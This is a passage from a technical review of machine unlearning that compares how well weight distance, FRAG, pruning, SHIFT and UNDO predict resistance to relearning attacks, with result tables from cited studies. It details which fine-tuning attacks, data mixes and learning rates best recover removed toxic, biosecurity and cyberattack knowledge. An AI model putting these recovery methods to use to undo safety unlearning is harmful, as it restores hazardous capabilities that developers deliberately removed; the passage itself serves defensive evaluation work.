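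Catastrophic Forgetting needs a much longer run. After three epochs it had forgotten nothing. After 30 it appeared to have forgotten some of the images, but the attack brought accuracy on them back to 93.6%. Resistance was still improving quickly at the end of the sweep, with accuracy after the attack falling from 82.2% at 50 epochs to 66.1% at 100. The method's lower rank may therefore partly reflect where the sweep ended. A longer run might match Weight Distortion's resistance, though test accuracy before the attack was also still falling.

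The table makes Weight Distortion's test accuracy even harder to explain. One epoch of this method followed by the attack amounts to eleven epochs of fine-tuning on retained images. Ten epochs without the attack start from the same kind of noisy weights, so they should give nearly the same model. But the attacked model scores 90.1% on test images and 61.1% on forgotten ones, while the unattacked model scores 86.3% and 52.8%.

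The unlearning and attack phases must differ in some way. Siddiqui and colleagues mention a decaying learning rate for the attack but not for unlearning, and a decaying rate often improves a model's final accuracy. If that is the cause, some of the rise in accuracy on forgotten images comes from better training, not from recovery of the forgotten data. The retrained model would show no such rise, because its original training had already ended with a decaying rate. Weight Distortion may then be somewhat closer to the retrained model than it appears in the published figures.

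### What the learning rate allows

The slow start of Catastrophic Forgetting has a simple possible cause. Because Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent size, a λ that makes the gradient a thousand times larger still leaves the step at about the learning rate. Roughly, then, no weight can move farther than

learning rate × number of steps,

whatever λ is. (The limit is not strict. With Adam's usual settings, a weight whose gradient suddenly jumps after a long quiet period can briefly take steps about three times as large.)

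The 49,500 retained images make 387 steps per epoch at a batch size of 128, which the researchers give for the original training. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight can move by at most 0.0039 in one epoch, 0.039 in ten and 0.39 in a hundred. Weight decay would need at least five epochs to bring a typical weight of 0.02 to zero. This fits the table, where Catastrophic Forgetting has no effect after three epochs but starts to work by ten. Raising the weight decay tenfold would not have helped much in the first epoch, but raising the learning rate could have.

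Weight Distortion is not subject to the limit because it adds its noise before training begins. The noise alone moves ResNet-18 a distance of about 66. Weight Dist Reg could move it at most about 13 in one epoch, even if every step moved every weight directly away from its original value. Siddiqui and colleagues write that their methods are efficient even after a single epoch, but Weight Distortion is the only one of the three that they tested after one epoch. Weight Dist Reg probably cannot match Weight Distortion in one epoch at that learning rate.

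Below the limit, λ affects how consistently the steps point away from the original weights. Suppose the retain-set gradient on a weight fluctuates around zero with a typical size of 0.0003. With λ = 0.1, the penalty's steady push on ResNet-18 is a tenth of that size, and the weight drifts away at about 10% of the maximum speed. Raising λ to 1 gives about 71%, and raising it to 10 gives more than 99%, so larger values barely increase the speed further. This estimate ignores the retain loss's resistance to large moves, which depends on the curvature discussed earlier.

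An owner can check whether λ is limiting the distance by multiplying λ by ten and measuring the distance again. If the distance barely changes, the learning rate and number of steps are probably the limit, and tuning λ further is unlikely to help. In the ResNet-34 failure, a 28% weaker push would slow the drift by about 28% if λ were small, but would hardly matter if λ were already large.

### The attack has settings too

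The same limit applies to the attacker, whose ten epochs can move each weight by at most 0.039, or about 0.021 if the learning rate falls smoothly to a tenth of its starting value, as the reported decay factor of 0.1 suggests. Weight Distortion's noise moves a typical weight by 0.02, so with that decay the attack could barely return such a weight to its original value even if every step moved it in that direction.

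An attacker may not need to return all the way to the original weights, since many sets of weights can encode the same images. But the methods that survive this attack are the ones that move the weights farthest, and the attack can undo little of that movement. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the rate used in the original training, it could move each weight ten times as far. Siddiqui and colleagues report no attack at that rate, so some of Weight Distortion's apparent strength may come from a weak attack.

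It is better to try several learning rates and report the worst result for the defender. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this with two language models of about 3 billion parameters that had unlearned facts about celebrities. One attack trained the models on 10% or 30% of the forget set and tested them on the rest. The other trained them on 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples unrelated to those facts. For each attack, they tried three learning rates, recorded the highest accuracy reached at any point, and averaged three runs.

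Training on forgotten facts worked best as an attack at learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.00001, while training on ordinary instructions worked best between 0.0000001 and 0.000001. An evaluator who tuned the learning rate for the first attack and reused it for the second could easily and wrongly conclude that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions won't recover forgotten facts. A Qwen model unlearned with gradient ascent scored 63.6% on forgotten facts after training on ordinary instructions alone, compared with 52.6% after training on a tenth of the forget set.

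These scores need a baseline, though. Yang and colleagues excluded the questions that an unlearned model still answered correctly, so every model started at 0%. Each question had three options, so a model that guessed afresh after the attack would get about a third right without recovering anything. A score of 15% or 30% is therefore poor evidence of recovery, while 63.6% is hard to explain by guessing. A model retrained without those facts would be a proper reference, but it is hard to produce one when a language model learned the facts in pretraining.

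The sweep should include learning rates above the one used for unlearning and others well below it. TAR, for example, failed at a tenth of the lowest rate it had simulated.

The attacker's data and the length of the attack also change the result. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the forgotten answers a 3-billion-parameter Llama model could reproduce after RMU. The unlearned model scored 0.054, compared with 0.064 for the retrained model. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on retained data raised its score to 0.123 and fine-tuning on forgotten data raised it to 0.139, but fine-tuning on both together raised it to 0.755.

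In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, the undefended model, which had unlearned with a method that lowers the probability of the forgotten answers, began with 26% accuracy on biosecurity questions. Three epochs of relearning raised this to 51%, and a shorter attack could have missed much of the recovery. (The length of unlearning matters for such methods as well as the length of the attack.)

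### A tuning procedure

Siddiqui and colleagues chose settings using test accuracy and forget-set accuracy, but SCRUB's failure shows that these two numbers cannot identify a setting that resists recovery. For Weight Dist Reg, favouring test accuracy may even lead an owner to choose a λ too small to protect the model. The following procedure also uses results from the attack to choose settings.

1. Choose a practice forget set of atypical examples. Train an original model on all the data and a retrained model without the practice set, both with the architecture that will be released.
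2. Unlearn the practice set at about five settings. For Weight Dist Reg, space the values of λ by factors of ten. For Weight Distortion, try noise of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, or equivalent fractions of each layer's typical weight.
3. For each model, record the weight distance, the typical change per weight, test accuracy and forget-set accuracy. Reject any model whose test accuracy falls below a minimum chosen in advance.
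4. If the distance stops growing as λ rises but is still small, increase the learning rate or the number of steps and repeat the sweep.
5. Attack every remaining model at three or more learning rates, with no forgotten examples, with 10 and with 100. Save the accuracy on the other forgotten examples throughout, along with test accuracy, and keep the worst result for the defender.
6. Put the retrained model through exactly the same attacks, and subtract its worst result from each unlearned model's.
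7. Among models with similar test accuracy, choose the setting with the smallest difference. Repeat it with new random seeds and a second practice set before using it on a real request.

An owner can retrain one model per practice set, use it to choose settings, and reuse those settings for later deletion requests. Retraining for every request would make unlearning unnecessary. The second practice set guards against settings that happen to suit only the first. Any change of architecture requires a new sweep, as the ResNet-34 result shows.

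Test accuracy should be recorded alongside distance because damage to a model also moves its weights. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the models that scored highest on the distance measure were ones that noise had ruined. Weight Distortion could easily produce such a model with too much noise and too little fine-tuning.

Comparing how much accuracy models regain is also unfair when they forgot different amounts. Xiao and colleagues therefore saved a checkpoint after every epoch of unlearning, up to a fixed limit on how much general language ability the model could lose. They attacked each checkpoint separately, then compared methods at checkpoints with almost the same accuracy on the forgotten material. Their method kept its advantage in this comparison. The same approach would suit Weight Dist Reg because a single run passes through many distances from the original weights, so an owner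 could attack the intermediate models without starting new runs.

Final accuracy also doesn't show how quickly the model relearned. To measure this, Tran and Woo fine-tune the unlearned model on the forget set and add up, over the steps, how far its loss remains above the level that training on the forget set would eventually reach. They call this sum the relearning convergence delay. If the excess is 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 at four successive steps, the delay is 3.75. They treat a larger delay as better, but a model ruined by noise may also relearn slowly, so it is safer to compare the delay with the retrained model's than to maximise it.

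The computation is manageable for small classifiers. At a minute and a half per epoch, testing five noise levels with one epoch of unlearning each takes under eight minutes. Attacking each of the five models at three learning rates, without any forgotten examples, takes just under four hours, and including the other two attack sizes triples that. For Weight Dist Reg at 100 epochs, the unlearning alone takes more than twelve hours, so it makes sense to look for a shorter schedule first. These estimates exclude the practice models, which take about three hours each.

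Siddiqui and colleagues publish no sweep of λ, the noise level or the attack's learning rate, and they don't vary the number of epochs for Weight Dist Reg or CBFT. Yang and colleagues sweep λ for a different penalty, which discourages a network from hiding knowledge by strengthening the units that suppress it. On the celebrity facts, λ = 0.0001 left the model highly vulnerable, 0.001 protected it, and 0.01 protected it but began to reduce accuracy on facts it should have kept. They used 0.0001 on TOFU, so their chosen value differed tenfold between two datasets even with the same method and model size. The most useful missing experiment for Weight Dist Reg is a sweep of λ on ResNet-34, with the attack tuned as well.

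## Does distance predict robustness in language models?

Siddiqui and colleagues linked distance to robustness in image classifiers with 11 to 21 million weights. Language models have far more weights, and they often learn the data to be forgotten during a short fine-tuning run that follows a long pretraining run. Two studies from 2026 measured weight distance in language models and reached conflicting conclusions.

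### Detoxified models that moved farther

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) introduces REPO, a method for making language models write less toxic text. It uses about 24,600 prompts, each with a harmless and a toxic continuation. REPO trains a small extra network to distinguish the two kinds of continuation using the language model's internal representation of each token. It also trains the language model to make these representations indistinguishable, while keeping its predictions on the harmless text close to those of the original model.

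The researchers compared REPO with DPO and NPO, which work on output probabilities instead. DPO raises the probability of the harmless continuation relative to the toxic one, and NPO lowers the probability of the toxic one. They then fine-tuned each model for three epochs on ten toxic examples and averaged the results over three runs. The table gives toxicity before and after this fine-tuning attack, measured as the estimated probability that a reader would find the text toxic. "Paired" prompts resemble the training data, while "provocative" prompts come from a separate collection designed to draw out toxic text.

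| Model and prompts | Original model | REPO | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, paired | 0.281 | 0.116 → 0.169 | 0.143 → 0.202 | 0.144 → 0.200 |
| GPT-2 Medium, provocative | 0.513 | 0.206 → 0.294 | 0.230 → 0.377 | 0.224 → 0.357 |
| Gemma-2B, paired | 0.208 | 0.083 → 0.108 | 0.247 → 0.255 | 0.146 → 0.169 |
| Gemma-2B, provocative | 0.486 | 0.215 → 0.257 | 0.439 → 0.461 | 0.244 → 0.304 |

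REPO was the least toxic after the attack in every row. It had also moved the weights substantially farther than DPO and NPO had, especially in the middle and final layers. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues describe this as consistent with Siddiqui and colleagues' finding. The two papers are not fully independent, because Eleni Triantafillou and Gintare Karolina Dziugaite worked on both.

Most of REPO's lead over DPO and NPO existed before the attack. On the paired prompts, the attack raised GPT-2 Medium's toxicity by nearly the same amount after REPO (0.053), DPO (0.056) and NPO (0.059). REPO's rise was clearly smaller than both of the others only for GPT-2 Medium on the provocative prompts, at 0.088 compared with 0.133 for DPO and 0.147 for NPO. The table therefore shows that REPO removes more toxicity, but gives only limited evidence that the removal is harder to undo.

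The link with distance is also only a correlation across three methods that differ in several ways. REPO used a learning rate two to ten times as high as DPO and NPO, which by itself would tend to move the weights farther. It also acts on internal representations and concentrates its changes on toxic tokens, so its robustness could come from where it changes the model rather than how far it moves the weights. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run REPO at several learning rates, so that the weights move different distances, and attack the resulting models.

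Two other methods in the same study, RMU and Circuit Breakers, would have been a harder test of whether distance predicts robustness, but the researchers plot weight distances only for REPO, DPO and NPO. RMU used the same learning rate as REPO on GPT-2 Medium, and Circuit Breakers used one ten times as high, so both may have moved the weights a long way. Yet the attack raised toxicity on the provocative prompts from 0.363 to 0.463 after RMU, and from 0.332 to 0.678 after Circuit Breakers, which left that model more toxic than the original.

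### Recovering facts about invented authors

Chen and colleagues tested distance more directly, across several unlearning methods. They made Llama models with about 1 billion and 3 billion weights forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the data in TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors.

They measured forgetting by extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest word for word. A model that needs the first 18 tokens of a 20-token answer scores 1 − 18/20 = 0.1, and one that needs only the first five scores 0.75.

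Each attack fine-tuned the unlearned model on retained data, forgotten data or both, for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.00001. The table shows results for the attack that used both kinds of data on the smaller Llama model, averaged over the three forget-set sizes. Utility is a combined score on material the model should still know.

| Method | Weight distance | Extraction strength before the attack | After the attack | Utility before the attack |
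|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 3.0 | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| GradDiff | 0.6 | 0.123 | 0.441 | 0.498 |
| NPO | 0.7 | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.487 |
| RMU | 0.8 | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.401 | 0.199 |
| FRP | 111.5 | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.384 |
| Selective Pruning | 120.6 | 0.124 | 0.237 | 0.486 |

GradDiff raises the loss on forgotten data while lowering it on retained data. Selective Pruning removes units that respond more strongly to forgotten text than to retained text. Chen and colleagues' own method, FRP, prunes individual weights instead.

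The retrained model fits the distance hypothesis worst. It resisted the attack best but lies only 3.0 from the original, while Selective Pruning moved forty times as far and allowed much more recovery. Siddiqui and colleagues' retrained classifiers were far from the originals because they trained from random weights. Here, the original and retrained models both start from the same pretrained Llama and differ only in a short fine-tuning run, so they stay close. Moving such a model as far as possible from the original would take it well past the retrained model. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* instead tries to estimate where the retrained model lies and move the weights there.

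The table still gives some support to distance as a predictor of robustness, because the retrained model is farther from the original than any of the models unlearned by gradient training. The same holds for the larger Llama. A very small distance may therefore be a warning that a method hasn't moved the weights far enough, even though a large distance is little evidence of robustness.

The findings on loss barriers transferred to language models even less well. Chen and colleagues found no barrier between the original model and any of 42 models unlearned with GradDiff, NPO, RMU or FRP. Even so, FRP resisted recovery fairly well.

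### Scoring where the weights moved

Chen and colleagues propose a different predictor, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG). It measures whether unlearning changed weights that matter more for forgotten text than for retained text.

To compute it, they run the original model on 128 samples of forgotten text and 128 of retained text. For each weight w in a linear layer, they record how strongly its input responds to forgotten text, a_f, and to retained text, a_r. They then calculate two importance scores,

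F = |w| × a_f / a_r and R = |w| × a_r / a_f,

adding a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. F is high for weights that matter mainly for forgotten text, and R for those that matter mainly for retained text. If D is the squared change in each weight, then

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D).

The cosine compares two sets of numbers, each taken as one long list covering every layer. It is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when one list is zero wherever the other is nonzero.

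Suppose a model has two weights, A and B, both equal to 1. The input to A has strength 4 on forgotten text and 1 on retained text, and these strengths are reversed for the input to B. The importance scores for (A, B) are F = (4, 0.25) and R = (0.25, 4).

| Edit | Weight distance | cos(F, D) | cos(R, D) | FRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A by 1 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.062 | 0.94 |
| Move B by 1 | 1 | 0.062 | 0.998 | −0.94 |
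| Move both by 1 | 1.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Distance gives the same score to editing the right weight and editing the wrong one. It ranks the edit that moves both weights best, whereas FRAG ranks the edit that moves only A best.

FRAG uses a cosine, which ignores size, so moving A by 0.001 gives the same score as moving it by 1. An edit too small to make the model forget anything would therefore still score well. FRAG also squares the changes, which removes their sign, so strengthening a memory can score as well as weakening it.

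The score takes about 25 seconds to compute for the smaller Llama model, while the shortest attack takes about half an hour. An owner could therefore use it to choose which models to attack first.

### How well each measure ranks the models

To compare the two predictors, Chen and colleagues used rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree. A value of −1 would mean models with higher scores always recovered less, and 0 would mean the score did not help to rank models by recovery. They used the combined attack and excluded models that unlearning had ruined, which left thirty models from five methods, three forget-set sizes and two model sizes.

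| Models compared | Distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 15 smaller models | −0.56 | −0.92 |
| 15 larger models | −0.17 | −0.72 |
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| The 24 not made with FRP | −0.10 | −0.74 |

The last row matters because FRP chooses weights using the same importance scores as FRAG, so FRP would naturally score highly on FRAG. According to these figures, FRAG still predicts robustness when FRP is excluded, while distance becomes almost useless as a predictor.

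Combining the two model sizes is a slightly unfair test of whether distance predicts robustness, since a larger model can move farther simply because it has more weights. The figure of −0.56 for the smaller models is the strongest evidence in this study that distance does predict robustness, but the relationship is much weaker than the image classifier results suggested.

The FRAG correlations need checking, though. The paper lists the distance, FRAG score and recovery for individual models, and recalculating from these reproduces every distance correlation in the table but gives only about −0.60 for FRAG over all 30 models and −0.30 without FRP. Rounding can't explain the difference, because resolving every tie between rounded scores in FRAG's favour gives only about −0.64 and −0.38. Chen and colleagues may have used a different version of the scores for the correlations, and their released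 code should help to settle this. FRAG beats distance on either set of figures, but the published scores support a much smaller advantage.

FRAG is also of little use for choosing among ordinary unlearning methods. GradDiff, NPO and RMU change nearly all the weights a little, and their scores, multiplied by 100, mostly lie between 0 and 0.01. Selective Pruning scores between about 0.2 and 1.6, and FRP scores above 2. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG separates selective edits from diffuse ones much better than it ranks the diffuse ones.

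Among the 18 models made with GradDiff, NPO or RMU, the published scores give a rank correlation of about +0.09 between FRAG and recovery, so FRAG is nearly useless as a predictor. Distance does worse. Its correlation is +0.38, which means that models that moved farther tended to recover more. This may be partly because larger forget sets both moved the weights farther and left more to recover. Neither measure can replace testing with a recovery attack when choosing among these three methods.

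The correlation also depends on the importance score. When Chen and colleagues replaced their score with Fisher information, a common gradient-based measure, the correlation for the smaller models changed from −0.92 to +0.57. They compared importance scores on the same 15 models they used to evaluate FRAG, so a test on new models and methods would be more convincing.

### Forgetting by pruning, and what it costs

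FRP, or Forget-Retain Pruning, turns the same idea into an unlearning method. It needs no training.

1. Run the original model on samples of forgotten and retained text, and compute F and R for every feed-forward weight.
2. Within each row of a weight matrix, rank the weights by F, by R and by absolute size.
3. Score each weight as its F rank, minus β times its R rank, plus λ times its size rank.
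4. Set the highest-scoring 3% of weights in each row to zero.

β controls how strongly FRP avoids weights that matter for retained text, and λ controls how strongly it favours large weights, whose removal changes the model more. The paper labels what appear to be the same TOFU results as β = 0 in one table and β = 0.05 in another, so anyone reproducing the results would need to check β in the code.

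The best evidence that the choice of weights matters comes from two methods that moved the weights nearly the same distance. On the smaller Llama model with the largest forget set, Selective Pruning moved them 120.1, and the combined attack raised extraction strength by 0.144. FRP moved them 122.8, and the rise was 0.049. FRP's utility was lower, at 0.366 compared with 0.499, so part of its advantage may come from damage to the model. But FRP also did better than RMU at a matched utility of about 0.52, where the rise was 0.156 for FRP and 0.304 for RMU.

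FRP's resistance is also limited. It slows the combined attack but is much less resistant than the retrained model. After ten epochs of the attack instead of one, extraction strength reached 0.752 for FRP, compared with 0.820 for NPO, 0.999 for RMU and only 0.365 for the retrained model.

The drawback is clearer in a larger model. Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on WMDP-cyber, a set of four-option questions about cyberattacks. The attacker fine-tuned only on retained data. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. MMLU is a general knowledge test, and the FRAG scores are multiplied by 100.

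| Model | Weight distance | FRAG × 100 | Cyber questions before the attack | After the attack | MMLU before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | – | 58.3 | 58.1 | 78.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 0.19 | 47.9 | 55.2 | 78.2 |
| Random noise | 404 | 0.39 | 56.2 | 53.5 | 74.0 |
| FRP | 443 | 9.20 | 42.9 | 41.7 | 66.8 |
| Selective Pruning | 464 | 3.15 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 76.4 |
| GradDiff | 507 | 0.004 | 24.5 | 27.5 | 72.6 |

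FRP lowered general knowledge accuracy from 78.8% to 66.8%, and the model still answered 42.9% of the cyber questions correctly, far above the 25% expected from guessing. The attack recovered nothing further, but the model had forgotten less than half of its cyber knowledge, which is a poor defence against misuse. Few developers would accept losing twelve points of general knowledge for that.

GradDiff's result is surprising because Chen and colleagues mark it as degenerate and leave it out of their ranking. The model moved farthest from its original weights, and its score on cyber questions fell to the level of guessing and then recovered by only three points. It also kept more general knowledge than FRP. Distance ranks it as the most robust model, which fits the small recovery, while FRAG ranks it last.

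The exclusion may be justified, since a model can pass multiple-choice tests and still write nonsense, and GradDiff did ruin a 7-billion-parameter model in a separate test on news articles. But the paper doesn't explain the exclusion for Qwen, and GradDiff's MMLU score alone can't justify it when FRP's is lower. If Qwen works normally after GradDiff, it is a counterexample to the claim that robust edits must be selective. Attacking it with forgotten data as well would be a useful check, since that attack recovers more.

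### Random noise that moves as far as pruning

The paper's simplest argument against using distance to predict robustness is the noise row in the table, where Chen and colleagues added noise of 0.004 to the Qwen model. The noisy model moved about as far from its original weights as the FRP model but forgot almost nothing, so an attack had almost nothing to recover. Judged only by distance and the change in accuracy during the attack, it would seem at least as robust as the FRP model.

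FRAG avoids this mistake only because it subtracts the retained-text term. The noise affects weights that matter for forgotten text and weights that matter for retained text equally, so the two cosines nearly cancel. Without the subtraction, the noise would score about 0.38 and FRP about 0.22. Halving the noise also halved the distance, to 202, but left the FRAG score unchanged.

This control shows that distance alone can't prove a model has forgotten, but it doesn't test Weight Distortion, which adds noise and then fine-tunes on the retain set. The attack includes a short version of that second step, since it fine-tunes the noisy model on retained data for one epoch. Accuracy afterwards was 53.5%, so the fine-tuning did not make this model forget much either.

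The noise was also mild for a network this wide. Kaiming initialisation would give Qwen's feed-forward weights a typical size of about 0.020 in layers with 5,120 inputs per unit and 0.012 in layers with 13,824. The noise, at 0.004, was only a fifth to a third as large. Siddiqui and colleagues' noise was about as large as fresh random weights in ResNet-18's widest layers, so it erased far more of the original model. FRP moved the model about as far as the noise did, but by changing 3% of the feed-forward weights by about 0.025 each. A fair test of Weight Distortion on Qwen would use stronger noise and fine-tune for long enough to restore general knowledge.

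### Moving the weights away deliberately

Chen and colleagues use distance to predict robustness, but they trained none of their models with a reward for distance. A measure can predict poorly across unrelated methods and still be worth increasing within one method. For example, people's weight is a poor guide to their strength, but an athlete may still get stronger by gaining muscle. The comparison of RMU, pruning and noise therefore doesn't show what would happen if an owner applied Weight Dist Reg to a language model and gradually raised λ.

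As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of Weight Dist Reg on a language model. A basic test would take little compute, since TOFU already provides retrained models and Chen and colleagues' attack on the smaller Llama takes about half an hour.

The closest evidence comes from a method that resembles Weight Distortion. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first took a small language model trained on both English and Korean, and trained it to copy the outputs of a model that had learned only English, until the two behaved almost identically on both languages. When they then fine-tuned both models on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

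This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the two copying models had nearly the same outputs but started from different weights. It supports Siddiqui and colleagues' argument that changing a model's behaviour is not enough if its weights remain close to ones that hold the forgotten knowledge. But the random starting weights were far from the original ones and also contained no Korean, so the experiment can't show how much distance alone contributes.

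Lee and colleagues then developed UNDO, which covers the range between keeping the old weights and starting again.

1. Unlearn with an ordinary method.
2. Make a damaged copy by replacing each weight θ with (1 − α)θ + αβN, where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weight to remove, and β sets the noise level.
3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs.

With α = 0.25 and no noise, every weight shrinks by a quarter, which moves the model by a quarter of the length of its weight vector. In the Korean experiment, resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with α. In a similar experiment on multiplication and division, resistance improved meaningfully only when α was at least 0.55. The noise level mattered much less. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining without the unwanted data, using 60–80% of the computation that retraining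 needs.

These results are hard to explain by selectivity alone. UNDO shrinks every weight by the same proportion, regardless of which ones matter for the forgotten text, so that step would probably score near zero on FRAG. But a larger α also requires more repair training, so either the damage or the longer repair could account for the extra resistance. The researchers also do not report how far the repaired weights ended up from the originals.

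The advantage was less clear in a more realistic test. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and no noise to Gemma-2-2B, using questions about hazardous biology and cyberattacks. It made both underlying unlearning methods more resistant, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and some competing methods balanced resistance and general knowledge about as well. The researchers suspect they trained the damaged model too little, since the repair used only 0.015% as much data as pretraining.

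## Choosing where the weights go as well as how far

Suppose a language model has just two weights. The base model is at (0, 0), and fine-tuning it on all the data produces the original model at (3, 4). The retained data determine only the first weight, which has to be 3. The second weight stores the forgotten data, and the larger it is, the more strongly the model favours the forgotten answer. Fine-tuning the base model on the retained data alone changes only the first weight, so the retrained model is at (3, 0).

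The retrained model is 4 away from the original. The point (3, 8) is also 4 away, and a model there handles the retained data as well as the retrained model does but favours the forgotten answer twice as strongly as the original does. Weight Dist Reg gives these two points the same score. It gives (3, −4) a better score because that point is 8 away, but a model there avoids the forgotten answer, which training without the forgotten data would not teach it to do.

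FRAG, the alignment score from the previous section, measures which weights moved but doesn't specify the values they should move to. Other researchers have tried to estimate where the weights should end up, or to remove old information from all the weights and rebuild only what the model should keep.

### Estimating where the retrained model is

*Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* introduced SHIFT, a method for models that learned the forgotten data during fine-tuning and whose owners still have the base weights. SHIFT relies on a trial step with two parts.

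1. Shrink the model by moving its weights a fraction ρ of the way back to the base. With ρ = ½, (3, 4) becomes (1.5, 2).
2. Heal the model by training it on retained data. This returns the first weight to 3 and leaves the second alone, giving (3, 2).

The net change is (0, −2), half the way from the original model to the retrained one. Dividing it by ρ gives (0, −4), and adding that to the original weights gives (3, 0). Healing restores whatever the model can learn from the retained data, so whatever stays missing came from the forgotten data.

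The paper's Proposition 1 generalises this. Let τ be the change that fine-tuning made, here (3, 4), and let P be the projection that keeps only the part of τ that the retained data determine, here (3, 0). The trial step then changes the weights by

−ρ(τ − Pτ) = ρ(θ_RS − θ₀),

where θ_RS is the retrained model and θ₀ the original. A trial step from (3, 0) ends at (3, 0), so the process stops there. From (3, 8) it leads to (3, 4), and from (3, −4) to (3, −2), so it corrects errors in both directions. A reward for distance has no such stopping point.

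The forgotten data need not have a weight of their own. Suppose the retained data instead require the two weights to add up to 7. Fine-tuning the base on them raises both weights equally, so the retrained model is at (3.5, 3.5). Shrinking the original gives (1.5, 2), and healing then adds 1.75 to each weight. The result is (3.25, 3.75), again halfway from the original to the retrained model. These two models are only 0.7 apart, so a method that moved the original's weights by 4 would go far past the retrained model.

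The proof assumes that the model's outputs change linearly with its weights and that healing continues until the model fits the retained data perfectly. In practice, fine-tuning is not linear and SHIFT heals for only 16 steps by default. To see how much this matters, the researchers tested the trial step, with 32 healing steps, on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned the invented authors in TOFU. On the forgotten answers, the original model's log-probability for the correct next token was 2.45 nats higher than the retrained model's (a drop of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7). The trial step, doubled because ρ was ½, removed 1.9 nats of this gap, or about 80%.

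That figure counts only tokens whose change fell outside the range typical for authors the model had never seen. A plain average over all the forgotten tokens gives about 1.5 nats, or 61%. The doubled step also raised the log-probability of correct answers about unseen authors by 0.96 nats, and longer healing did not remove this side effect.

### Using the estimate

Because of such side effects, SHIFT uses the trial model only to estimate what the retrained model would predict. It then trains the real model to reproduce those predictions, a technique called distillation.

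1. Shrink and heal a copy of the current model.
2. On each token of the forgotten answers, compare the copy's predictions with the current model's, and extrapolate the change by 1/ρ.
3. Discard the copy. Train the current model to match the extrapolated predictions on forgotten answers and the original model's predictions on retained ones.
4. Repeat from the new model, for four rounds in all. The first round skips the extrapolation, because the estimate is least reliable then.

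The extrapolated predictions lower the probability of the memorised token and raise the probability of plausible alternatives. When the researchers removed the increase for alternatives, the unlearned model's behaviour on the forgotten answers ended nearly four times as far from the retrained model's. Keeping the trial model itself for four rounds matched the retrained model's behaviour on those answers about as well as SHIFT did, but cut utility from 0.705 to 0.573.

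Methods that only lower the probability of forgotten answers can overshoot the retrained model, just as a distance reward can. The paper measures this by comparing how well a membership test works on the unlearned model and on the retrained one. A score of 0 means the two match, and a score near −100 means the forgotten text is still as recognisable as before unlearning. A positive score means the forgotten text looks less familiar than text the model never saw, which could reveal that someone removed it. The table shows how the score changes with the learning rate.

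| Method | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | −98 | −54 | +49 | +57 | +57 |
| NPO | −100 | −70 | +8 | +37 | +52 |
| RMU | −98 | −41 | +50 | +50 | +46 |
| SHIFT | −97 | −74 | −23 | +6 | +6 |

The three older methods forget too little or too much depending on the learning rate. SHIFT also forgets too little at low learning rates, so it still needs enough training, but it levels off close to the retrained model instead of going well past it. Doubling the length of training gave a similar result, with NPO settling at +24 and SHIFT approaching 0 without crossing it.

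### SHIFT under a relearning attack

In the paper's relearning test, the attacker fine-tunes on half of the forgotten authors. The table shows extraction strength on the other half, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.684 | 0.316 |
| Retrained | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| RMU | 0.029 | 0.195 |
| GradDiff | 0.048 | 0.111 |
| NPO | 0.071 | 0.076 |
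| SHIFT | 0.056 | 0.065 |

SHIFT finished slightly below the retrained model, so it passes the tamper-resistance test on this measure. On a second measure, the overlap between the model's wording and the correct answer, SHIFT finished slightly above the retrained model, at 0.365 compared with 0.353. RMU had forgotten more than SHIFT before the attack and recovered far more after it.

This attack was fairly easy to resist, though. It more than halved the original model's score, because fine-tuning on some authors damaged what the model knew about the others. An attack that erases knowledge it is meant to recover can make a weak defence look strong. NPO also came close to passing, but its score on the same benchmark more than doubled when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on forgotten and retained data together. The SHIFT experiments used only forgotten authors as attack data, so they don't show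 whether SHIFT would withstand the combined attack.

### Why matching the retrained model's outputs may not be enough

SHIFT trains the model's outputs, and in theory this also brings the weights to the right place, though the proof again depends on linearity. In real networks, Lee and colleagues found that a bilingual model trained to match an English-only model's outputs still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it.

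Suppose, for example, that a model's output on a forgotten question is a memory weight multiplied by a switch weight. The original model has a memory of 4 and a switch of 1, so it outputs the forgotten answer, 4. The retrained model has a memory of 0 and a switch of 1, so it outputs 0. An unlearning method can also reach 0 by setting the switch to 0 and leaving the memory at 4.

If we fine-tune both models on the forgotten answer, with the loss ½(output − 4)² and a step size of 0.05, the retrained model outputs 0.2 after one step and the unlearned one outputs 3.2. The unlearned model recovers more because its intact memory makes the gradient on the switch four times as large as the gradient on the retrained model's memory, and also multiplies the effect of any change in the switch. Turning off the switch moves the weights by 1 and erasing the memory moves them by 4, so in this example distance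 happens to indicate correctly which model recovers the answer more easily.

### Damaging the weights and rebuilding them

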